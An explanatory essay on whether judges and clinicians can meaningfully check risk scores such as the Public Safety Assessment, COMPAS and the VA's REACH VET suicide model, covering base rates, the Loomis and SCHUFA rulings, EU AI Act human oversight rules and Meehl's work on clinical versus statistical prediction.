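# Human oversight of risk scores in courts and psychiatric care: can judges and clinicians check them?

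## Risk scores in courts and psychiatric care, and what it means to check one

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates how likely a future event is. Criminal courts in the United States use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial, and some use them in sentencing and parole. Health services use them to estimate the risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. The score is nearly always advisory, and a judge or clinician makes the final decision. Officials who introduce the tools tend to present this as the safeguard, reasoning that a trained person is there to notice if the score is wrong.

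*AI in the court* (O'Brien and Kang, 2018) describes a hearing in Cleveland in August 2017, on the first day that Judge Jimmy Jackson Jr.'s court used risk-assessment software. The defendant, an 18-year-old with no record, had been arrested with a small bag of cocaine at a traffic stop. The front of his case file showed a score of two out of six for the likelihood of committing another crime and one out of six for the likelihood of skipping court. His public defender asked the judge to consider the scores, and added a fact they did not take into account, that he had missed two days of school while in jail and could be expelled if he missed two more. Jackson released him on a personal bond, with no bail to pay. The defender said afterwards that the low score had helped. It may have, but Jackson might have released a first-time defendant without it, and one hearing is not enough to tell.

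The psychiatric case comes from a Bronx clinic of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for US military veterans. Every month, a VA program called REACH VET scores patients' health records and flags the 0.1% with the highest estimated risk of suicide. Deccan Herald's *Can an algorithm prevent suicide* follows Barry, a 69-year-old Vietnam veteran with two past suicide attempts, who learned at a clinic visit that he was on the list. A coordinator calls in flagged patients, and a doctor explains the warning and goes through a safety plan, which can include storing guns apart from ammunition. The article also describes Chris, 36, a former Marine with post-traumatic stress who had a suicidal episode with a gun in 2016. The algorithm had never flagged him, although some of his therapists thought it should have.

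Jackson could accept or reject the score he had for the man in front of him, but Chris's therapists had nothing to assess. A clinician can dismiss a flag she thinks is mistaken, but when no flag appears, she has to identify the patient on her own.

### How the Public Safety Assessment turns a record into a recommendation

O'Brien and Kang do not name Cleveland's software, but both scores match what the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would give an 18-year-old with no record. New Jersey uses the PSA statewide, and it is simple enough to calculate by hand.

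Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, created the Public Safety Assessment in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Readiness*. Only about half of those cases were usable. In the others, the records were incomplete or the court had kept the defendant in jail, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The court's decision determines whose outcomes can be observed, so errors about everyone else stay hidden.

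*How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, lists the nine factors the developers chose: age at arrest, a violent current offence, another charge pending at the time, prior misdemeanour convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed hearings in the past two years, older missed hearings, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different subsets of the nine produce a failure-to-appear score from 1 to 6, a new-arrest score from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

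The weights come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability *p* of an event from several factors at once:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a factor and each *b* is a weight that the method fits to past cases. Raising the constant *e* to the power *b* gives an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of the event multiply when the factor is present. In a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019), the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp explains that the PSA's points derive from these odds ratios, which the developers simplified to make scoring easier. (In the fitted model it is the logarithms of the odds ratios that add up, so a tally of simplified ratios is already an approximation.) The points for the new-arrest score, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), are these:

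| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A second table converts the total to a six-point scale. A total of 0 gives a score of 1, a total of 1 or 2 gives a score of 2, and so on up to 9 or more, which gives a score of 6. The Cleveland defendant would get two points for his age and none for anything else, so his score would be 2. At 23 he would have scored 1. A 21-year-old arrested while an earlier charge is pending, with one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year, would get 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing.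 His total of 7 gives a score of 5. The separate failure-to-appear table gives him a 4. If the new charge is a violent one, he also gets the violence flag.

To turn scores into recommendations, each jurisdiction has to write its own table, now called a Release Conditions Matrix, that matches them to conditions of release. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the version in Dane County, Wisconsin, combined the scores with local policies and values, state law and available resources. It produced a recommendation on bail and supervision that did not bind the court commissioner. Two counties could therefore give the same defendant identical scores and opposite recommendations without either making a statistical mistake. A judge who overrides a recommendation may be disputing the estimate of risk, or may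 accept the estimate and disagree with the county about how much risk to tolerate. The court record can look the same in both cases.

The formula has no input for housing, employment, mental health, substance use or school. In the Cleveland hearing, the threat of expulsion was less relevant to whether the defendant would offend than to how jail would harm him. A judge can properly weigh that harm, but it would not show that the score was wrong.

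The PSA is also limited because it predicts arrest rather than crime. Police arrest some people who have done nothing, and many offences lead to no arrest. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* uses marijuana possession to illustrate a related problem. Racial groups are estimated to use marijuana at roughly equal rates, but courts have historically convicted Black Americans of possession at higher rates, so a model trained on those convictions would overstate their risk. Checking the model against later convictions would not reveal the error.

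### Other instruments

COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts have used in sentencing as well as before trial, is much harder to inspect. The pretrial services association NAPSA objects in *Pretrial Assessments* that the company behind it refuses to share the factors and weights. A judge can question the facts that went into a COMPAS score but cannot recalculate it. The calculation itself may still be simple. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something close to a linear additive formula, much like the PSA.

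Most risk tools used in courts are actuarial, meaning that they combine fixed items by a fixed formula and leave no room for judgement in the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one system in the field built on modern machine learning, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs the program combines) at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. They suggest this is because court data consist of a few plain variables, such as age and criminal history, while elaborate methods gain most where data are rich and the patterns in them irregular. Simulations comparing machine learning with the older formulas have given mixed results.

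Psychiatric services have long used actuarial tools to assess the risk of violence. Tamayo Velasquez, Chang and Waddell (2024), in *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems*, describe several, including the VRAG-R, a 12-item instrument for predicting violence and reoffending in forensic patients. The Brøset Violence Checklist and the DASA cover only the very short term, so ward staff have to complete them repeatedly. A high rating can have severe consequences. Lee, Buchman and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications in psychiatric violence risk*, mention restraints, injections and involuntary hospitalisation.

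In structured professional judgement, the clinician rates a set list of risk factors and then reaches an overall judgement without a formula. The best-known instrument is the HCR-20, whose twenty factors fall under the headings historical, clinical and risk management. Because the result already includes the clinician's judgement, she has no independent number to overrule. Any check has to come from a colleague, a tribunal or later events.

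Suicide models run on health records are at the other end, since a computer does all the scoring. VA researchers began with 381 variables. Ronald Kessler of Harvard then cut the list to 61 with penalised regression, which drops variables that add too little. He told Government Executive (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) that the shorter model could perform better because, past a certain point, extra variables make predictions worse. The result was still a logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum, and the VA fixed the weights in 2017. The Deccan Herald article calls such algorithms black boxes, though, and for the clinician that was fair, since the flag came without a rationale.

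The VA switched to REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025, according to McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new model as using 650 predictors and ensemble methods, which merge the outputs of several models. No clinician could recalculate its score by hand. The model also includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). VA staff still decide whom to contact and what care to offer.

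### Thresholds, errors and base rates

A threshold is the score at which the recommendation changes. Suppose a model puts a defendant's chance of rearrest at 35%. Whether that counts as high risk is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it, a normative question, not an empirical one. REACH VET sets its threshold by rank. It flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, so the list stays at about 6,300 names a month whether the risk among patients is rising or falling.

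Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is someone who is flagged but would not have had the event, and a false negative is someone who is not flagged but has it. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The harm from a false positive depends on what follows the flag. A veteran may get an unwanted phone call, while a defendant may be given bail he cannot pay. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes a man who spent 83 days in jail before trial because he could not raise $7,500.

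When the event is rare, false positives far outnumber true ones even if the model is fairly good. If 100 of 10,000 patients will attempt suicide, a model that flags half of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 produces 50 true positives and 495 false ones.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 495 | 545 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,405 | 9,455 |
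| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 545 flagged patients, 50 are true cases, or 9%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 50%, and specificity is the share of other patients that it correctly does not flag, here 95%. If 10% of the patients were going to attempt suicide, the same model would flag 500 true cases and 450 others. Its positive predictive value would rise to 53% because the event is more common in this population, even though the model is no better.

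Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when the outcome is this rare. The model above is correct for 94.6% of patients, but a rule that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99%.

The invented figures are realistic. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found sensitivities of 45% to 82%, specificities of 91% to 95% and positive predictive values of 6% to 17%. Death by suicide is rarer than attempted suicide, so positive predictive values for it tend to be lower. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) applied the older REACH VET model to five months of 2018 data. In an average month, 179 of about 6.3 million patients died by suicide, including 3.4 of the 6,276 whom the model flagged.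 Even a perfect model's positive predictive value could not have passed about 2.8%, because the list had so many more places than there were deaths. Within 30 days, 5.2% of the flagged patients either attempted suicide or died by it.

Two further measures, AUC and calibration, do not depend on the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random person who has the event scores higher than a random person who does not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite put six pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens, so about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should go on to have the event. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would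 stay in the same order, but the predicted risks would be half what they should be. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be well calibrated but useless for telling patients apart. Calibration helps a judge who sees only "4 out of 6" understand how much risk a 4 represents, but very few validation studies of court tools report it.

### What counts as a check

People can rely on a score too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. Bernard Harcourt, a law professor at Columbia, told O'Brien and Kang that such expertise exerts a "real gravitational pull" on decision-makers, and that it is naive to expect people not to rely on it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement.

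The rate of agreement alone is not enough to identify either tendency. A judge who follows 95% of recommendations may be showing deference, which means following the advice because it was given, when her own assessment would have differed. Or she may have read each file and reached the same conclusion. A judge who overrides 40% may be averse to algorithms, or she may have private information, which means facts she knows but the score does not use, such as a witness's account.

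The first question about any system of oversight is whether the human ever departs from the score. If she never does, she adds nothing to it, even if she is senior and a firm rule makes the decision hers.

Departures from the score help only if they fall where the score is wrong. To test this, suppose a clinician reviews the 545 flagged patients and dismisses 200 of the flags. If she chose those 200 at random, about 18 of the patients would go on to attempt suicide, since 9% of all flagged patients do. If she notices something relevant that the model does not capture, the number should be clearly below 18. Her own impression of her accuracy will not help her much, because she would be right about nine times in ten even if she dismissed flags at random. If she dismissed all 545, she would be right 495 times but miss all 50 patients who were going to attempt suicide.

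The last question is whether the resulting decisions are better, which requires comparing the human alone, the human with the score, and the score alone. A judge with a score may decide better than the same judge without one, but still worse than the score alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly note that a tool may outperform judges when researchers test it in isolation, yet fail to improve decisions when judges receive it as advice. Oversight is a meaningful check in courts and clinics when the human sometimes departs from the score, mainly where it is wrong, and makes better decisions as a result.

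Whether the clinician made the list better depends on the intervention as well as the counts. Suppose that 10 of the 200 patients she dismissed were true cases. She has comfortably beaten chance and spared 190 people an intervention they did not need, but she has also withheld it from 10 who needed it. If the intervention is a phone call, that is a bad trade, and she should have left the list as it was. If it is detention in a locked ward, many people would judge it differently.

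## What the law and clinical guidance ask of the person who decides

A law that puts a person in charge of a decision may require only that she have the authority to depart from the score. It may also require her to understand the score or to justify how she uses it. A stricter law could require her employer to check whether her overrides improve decisions, but courts and legislators in the United States and Europe have mostly required much less.

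### Considering a score without relying on it: the Loomis case

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting, believing he had been the driver. Loomis said he had only driven the car afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges: fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, though the judge could still take them into account at sentencing. The Department of Corrections then prepared a background report and attached a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its ten-point scales.

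The report warned that risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge, Scott Horne, that the high scores were factors in determining the right sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

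Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) the Supreme Court of Wisconsin set out what a judge may do with such a score. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because its formula was a trade secret, that a sentence based on predictions about groups was not individualized, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It accepted that Loomis could not see the formula's weights, but he could check the 21 answers about his record printed in the report, including one that listed 12 earlier arrests. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The court held that taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate.

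The court said that basing a sentence on the score alone might violate the defendant's right to an individual sentence. But a judge who weighed the score alongside other factors could disagree with it where it did not fit the defendant. The use of COMPAS was therefore lawful only on the assumption that judges would check its scores.

The opinion's only figure for how often such disagreement should happen came from the Department of Corrections, which predicted that its staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases. The justices cited this figure without asking how often the staff were right to disagree. A 10% override rate would show that staff sometimes depart from the score, but they might do so in the wrong cases. Suppose that a tool's high-or-low label proves wrong for 300 of every 1,000 offenders. Staff who overrode 100 labels at random would correct about 30 wrong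 labels and make about 70 correct ones wrong, which would leave 340 wrong. More than half of their overrides would have to be right for the labels to improve.

They allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the terms of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender is supervised in the community. These limits are hard to apply together. If a judge decides, partly because of the score, that a man is too dangerous to supervise in the community, the likely alternative is prison. Horne's reasons for ruling out probation were close to this.

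The justices upheld the sentence because they accepted that the score had not determined it. At a hearing after the sentencing, Horne had said that he used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. He may well have been right, but nobody could test the claim, and he made it while defending his own decision. If he was right, the score neither harmed Loomis nor improved the sentence.

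The corroboration was also weaker than it sounds. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, which Horne had already counted against Loomis. A score computed from the same record a judge has just read will often agree with the judge, including when both are mistaken.

The court now requires judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence. An appeal court can review those reasons, but it cannot tell from them whether the judge would have found them as persuasive without seeing the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack's separate opinion raises the same difficulty. She wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Using dictionary definitions, she explained that to rely on something is to depend on it, while to consider it is to observe or weigh it. This is close to the difference between deferring to advice and using it. But the difference is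 in the judge's mind, so two judges could pass the same sentence with the same written reasons even if only one had relied on the score.

Other American rules require less of judges. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, Kentucky law in 2016 required sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment if the background report contained one. A judge can meet that duty whether she always follows the score or never does. Indiana's supreme court encouraged the use of such tools but said they were meant to help a judge decide how an offender should serve a sentence, not to determine its overall length.

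### The written warnings

The Wisconsin justices also ordered that any background report containing a COMPAS score must give the judge five warnings:

- The company that makes COMPAS keeps secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, and cannot single out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
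- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population.
- The company developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, rather than for sentencing.

*State v. Loomis* (2017), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, objected that encouraging scepticism does little to help judges decide how much to discount a score. Suppose a defendant scores 8 out of 10. The warning about minority offenders suggests that the score may be too high if he belongs to a minority, but it does not indicate by how much. The other four warnings do not indicate whether the score is too high or too low. A judge who took all five seriously could treat the 8 as a 7, treat it as a 4 or ignore it, with no way of knowing which was best.

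A table showing how many Wisconsin offenders with a score of 8 reoffended, broken down by race, would be more useful to a judge. It would have to come from a local calibration study, which the state had not completed.

The comment also argued that warnings were unlikely to overcome the pressure to use the tools. Judges work in a system that endorses the tools, and people tend to give more weight to expert-looking numbers than to other evidence. The comment cited anchoring, the tendency to let an available figure influence a later judgement even if the figure is poor evidence. A judge who sees a higher score than she expected may lengthen the sentence without realising why. The comment acknowledged that judges might instead discount the scores too heavily and fail to identify low-risk offenders. It concluded that courts should consider excluding tools whose methods are secret, or limiting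 their use until there is more research.

The court gave that second danger too little attention. All five warnings encourage the judge to trust the score less, as if overriding it were the cautious choice. But a judge who dismisses an accurate low score may imprison a man who would not have reoffended.

### When producing the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

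The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each automated result. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, the company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets, as the makers of COMPAS do. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

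The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. They relied on the referring German court's finding that, in almost all cases, banks refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. The judges also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not have the information. Because producing the score did count as a decision, SCHUFA could do so only under one of the three exceptions. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

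The Court of Justice of the European Union looked at what recipients do with scores in practice, whereas the Wisconsin justices accepted a judge's account of his own reasoning. A bank employee may have full authority to approve a loan despite a low score, but if employees almost never use that authority, the score can still count as the decision. The test is whether employees ever depart from the score, which a court can check in lending records.

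However, the test leaves unclear what drawing "strongly" on a score means in practice, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but the ruling does not settle whether refusal in 80% of cases would be. A high rate of agreement with the score also does not show whether loan officers, or judges, read the files.

The ruling also does not address whether departures from the score are sound. A bank that ignored one score in five, chosen at random, would have a better argument that it did not draw strongly on the scores, although its lending decisions would probably be worse.

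SCHUFA concerned private lending and does not settle how a criminal court may use a risk score. Article 22 also prohibits automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has given explicit consent or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards.

If a European hospital ran a suicide-risk model similar to REACH VET, and its staff contacted every patient it flagged and nobody else, they would be drawing strongly on the score by the court's reasoning. Whether Article 22 applied would then depend on how significantly the result affected the patient. A phone call from a coordinator might not be significant enough, but involuntary admission to a ward surely would be. If a clinician reviewed each name and regularly dismissed flags, the hospital could more plausibly claim that the clinician made the decision.

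### What the AI Act requires an overseer to be able to do

The EU's AI Act describes the human's role in more detail than either court did. It imposes duties on providers, which develop high-risk AI systems, and on deployers, which use them, such as public bodies or hospitals. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must supply the system so that the overseer has five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The illustrative examples on the right are not in the Act.

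| The overseer must be able to | Example for a risk score |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and detect malfunctions | Know how many false positives to expect, and notice if most patients on a ward suddenly score high |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Notice if she has started agreeing with scores before reading the files |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what probability a score of 4 out of 6 represents |
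| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Release a defendant whom the tool rates as high risk |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Suspend a model that scans health records every month |

These requirements go further than the Wisconsin warnings. An overseer who knew a tool's error rates and what each score meant would have some basis for deciding how far to trust it. But the requirements all concern what the overseer must be able to do. A judge with all five abilities could agree with every score for ten years, and nothing in Article 14 would require anyone to ask why. The article says oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a regulator might read "effectively" as requiring evidence that oversight achieves this, but the article sets no such test.

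The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a real second opinion in its rule on remote biometric identification, which covers systems that recognise people by features such as the face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. (EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement and border control if it would be disproportionate.) This rule suits identification because two people can compare the faces and see whether the match is right. With a 35% risk of reoffending, they could check that the inputs were correct, but only the later outcomes of many similar defendants would show whether 35% was a good estimate.

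Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. The Act therefore requires providers to alert clinicians to the danger of trusting a score too much, but not to the danger of trusting it too little, known as algorithm aversion. Like the warnings in Wisconsin, the rule treats excessive trust as the main problem, which could be a mistake for a tool that outperforms the people using it.

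The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* questions whether the duty will work even against excessive trust. It notes that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the causes also lie in the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A software company can explain automation bias in a manual, but it doesn't control how long a hospital gives a nurse to review each alert. A nurse with two minutes per alert could be fully aware of the bias and still lack the time to correct for it. The paper also argues that the duty will be difficult to enforce.

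Article 14 allows for measures that the deployer carries out, such as training or a second review, but the provider must identify them before the system goes on the market. At that stage, the provider may know little about how a particular ward is staffed or how many hearings a particular court holds.

The AI Act's human oversight requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, which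 includes human oversight among the postponed duties. The Act's bans on certain practices have already applied since 2 February 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2026). But there is not yet any experience of complying with Article 14, which covers human oversight.

### Competence and independence in clinical work

Writers on medical ethics have proposed a more demanding standard for clinicians. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful oversight of medical AI requires more than the formal presence of a human. The clinician also needs the knowledge to judge whether an output is true enough to act on, and enough independence from the system to reach her own view.

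Independence matters because a second opinion is most useful when it does not share the errors of the first. Tambone and colleagues call for research on "human–AI error convergence". In suicide prevention, this might happen if a psychiatrist and a model both rely mainly on past attempts and recent admissions. The psychiatrist would then confirm most of the model's flags, and both would tend to miss a patient who had never told anyone about his plans. She could meet every requirement of Article 14 and still add very little, unless she learned something from talking to patients that was not in their records.

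The paper also proposes a concept that could have the opposite effect. "Professional exigibility" is the point at which a validated AI capability is so well established and accessible that a professional can reasonably be expected to take it into account. Once a suicide model reached that point, a psychiatrist who ignored it might have to explain why. She could consider the score and still override it, but if she expects to have to justify only her overrides, she has a reason to agree when she is unsure. The framework is theoretical, and Tambone and colleagues present its application to the design of clinical systems as a hypothesis to be tested.

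### Power to override, and evidence that overriding helps

The Wisconsin ruling, Article 22 and Article 14 all provide for a person who can depart from an automated result, but none requires a court or hospital to find out whether such departures improve decisions. The Wisconsin justices said that risk tools need constant monitoring for accuracy as populations change, but they did not suggest monitoring the accuracy of the judges who use them.

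Checking overrides would require a record of the score, the person's decision and reasons, and the outcome. The approach in Justice Shirley Abrahamson's separate opinion in the Loomis case would have produced part of this record. She agreed with the result but wanted judges to evaluate, on the record, the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS, the risk tool in the case, and its relevance to the sentence. She acknowledged that trial courts are busy and have few resources. She also doubted that her own court understood COMPAS. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked how it worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from the company that made it.

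Written reasons of the kind she proposed would let a researcher see which grounds for overriding a score tended to be sound. A judge might override one high score because the defendant has a new job and another because he seemed remorseful, and several hundred such cases could show that a new job is an informative reason but apparent remorse is worthless. The automatic logging that the AI Act will require of high-risk systems could preserve the scores, but the outcomes would be harder to obtain. Because of the selective labels problem, a court would have the most difficulty checking overrides that deprive defendants of their liberty.

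## When a human override can improve on a score

A judge can improve on a risk score if she knows something relevant that the score leaves out and can tell it apart from the many things in a hearing that only seem relevant.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put this into a simple model. A tool predicts an outcome from recorded facts, *X*, such as age and past convictions. The judge sees *X* too, along with private information, *U*, which bears on the risk but is missing from the data. She also picks up noise, *ε*, meaning anything that sways her without telling her much about the risk:

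tool's prediction = *f*(*X*)

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

Here *f* and *g* are the rules that the tool and the judge use to turn their inputs into predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of *U*, and demeanour and fatigue as examples of noise, but a judge would struggle to distinguish remorse from demeanour. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022), a study of bail judges in a large US city, contains a clearer contrast. A defence lawyer's evidence of the defendant's strong local ties may help to predict whether he will come back to court, while the local football team's result that week will not, although it may still affect the judge.

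### How much noise cancels out good information

Take a group of defendants with identical recorded facts, and let *q* be the share of them who will go on to miss court or face a new arrest. If everyone in the group gets the same prediction *p*, the average squared error (the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts) is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same whatever anyone predicts, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Recht (2025) uses this kind of argument in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* to explain why formulas usually beat experts. When both have the same facts and the test is average performance, nobody can do better than predicting the group's actual rate, which past records estimate well. A judge who moved the whole group from 30% to 40% would only add error. To do better, she has to split the group and give higher predictions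 to the people who really are riskier.

Private information lets her do that. Suppose it shifts a defendant's true risk by *u* percentage points from the group's rate, and that she perceives this shift plus an error *e* that comes from noise. A well-calibrated score misses *u* completely, so its error is *u*, while hers is *e*. If the two average zero and are unrelated, her predictions are better than the score's only when

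average of *e*² < average of *u*²

Suppose *u* is typically about 5 points and *e* about 10. Their squares are 25 and 100, so replacing the score with her impression would quadruple the avoidable error. Her impression is still useful, but she should move only a fifth of the way towards it (25 divided by 125). That would reduce the average squared error slightly, from 25 with the score alone to 20.

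A judge must either release or detain, so she can't move her decision a fifth of the way from the score toward her own impression. If the threshold for detention is 30%, the score is 33% and her impression is 22%, the right compromise is about 31%. That is still above the threshold, so she should follow the recommendation to detain. A judge whose impressions are this noisy should rarely override the score. She should do so when the score is very close to the threshold, or when she has a fact so clear that noise hardly affects her judgment of it.

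This assumes that the score makes good use of *X*, but it may not. Angelova and colleagues point out that many pretrial tools are deliberately simple. The PSA, for instance, treats everyone aged 22 or younger alike. A judge could in principle improve on that without any private information, though she could just as easily give age too much weight.

### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). As Recht explains, Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula would predict more accurately, given the same facts and a short list of possible outcomes, and concluded that the formula would never do worse. Later research has mostly supported him. In a meta-analysis by Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006), statistical methods were 13% ahead in the most stringent set of studies.

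Meehl allowed for exceptions. In his example, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. In terms of the model, *u* is huge and *e* is close to zero, because a broken leg is easy to verify and its effect on a trip to the movies is obvious. A courtroom equivalent might be a defendant whose score is high because he missed two hearings, but whose lawyer produces records showing that the defendant was in intensive care on both dates.

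But Meehl did not think clinicians should be trusted to decide for themselves which of their cases were broken-leg exceptions. He accepted that a clinician might notice patterns no formula could, but he wanted her hunches to pass the same test as the formula's predictions. If she says that a patient is different, somebody should count how often she has been right when she has said so before. If her record in those cases is worse than the formula's, Meehl's advice was to ignore her.

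Some of his contemporaries rejected the whole exercise. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending, since he is either certain to reoffend or certain not to. Wisconsin's warning that COMPAS scores identify only groups is a milder version of the same objection. Recht quotes a good reply from Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist and early advocate of randomised trials, who wrote that if every patient were unique, doctors could not learn from their past patients either. Similarly, a judge who distrusts a group statistic because she has seen similar defendants before is also generalising from a group, but from a smaller sample and without written records.

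### Why people see too many broken legs

Most people have something unusual about them, and it is easy to forget that this is also true of others with the same score. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a test of this in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. Dawes told the rest of the committee that a formula had already screened out the weakest applicants. He then secretly forwarded any rejected applicants who seemed to have a particular strength that grades and test scores did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, another above it had a comparable one.

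A supportive mother in the public gallery may likewise persuade a judge that a defendant is a lower risk than his score suggests. She may well help to keep him out of trouble, but many other men with his score also have supportive mothers, and the reoffending rate for that score already includes them. Her support justifies predicting a lower risk for him only to the extent that the others lack such support.

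Hindsight makes the problem worse. Dawes and colleagues argue that once people know how a case turned out, they can nearly always find something earlier that seems to explain it. A psychiatrist whose patient attempted suicide after a divorce may come to treat divorce as a decisive warning sign. She is much less likely to think of the divorced patients who made no attempt, because nothing prompted her to look for a cause in their cases.

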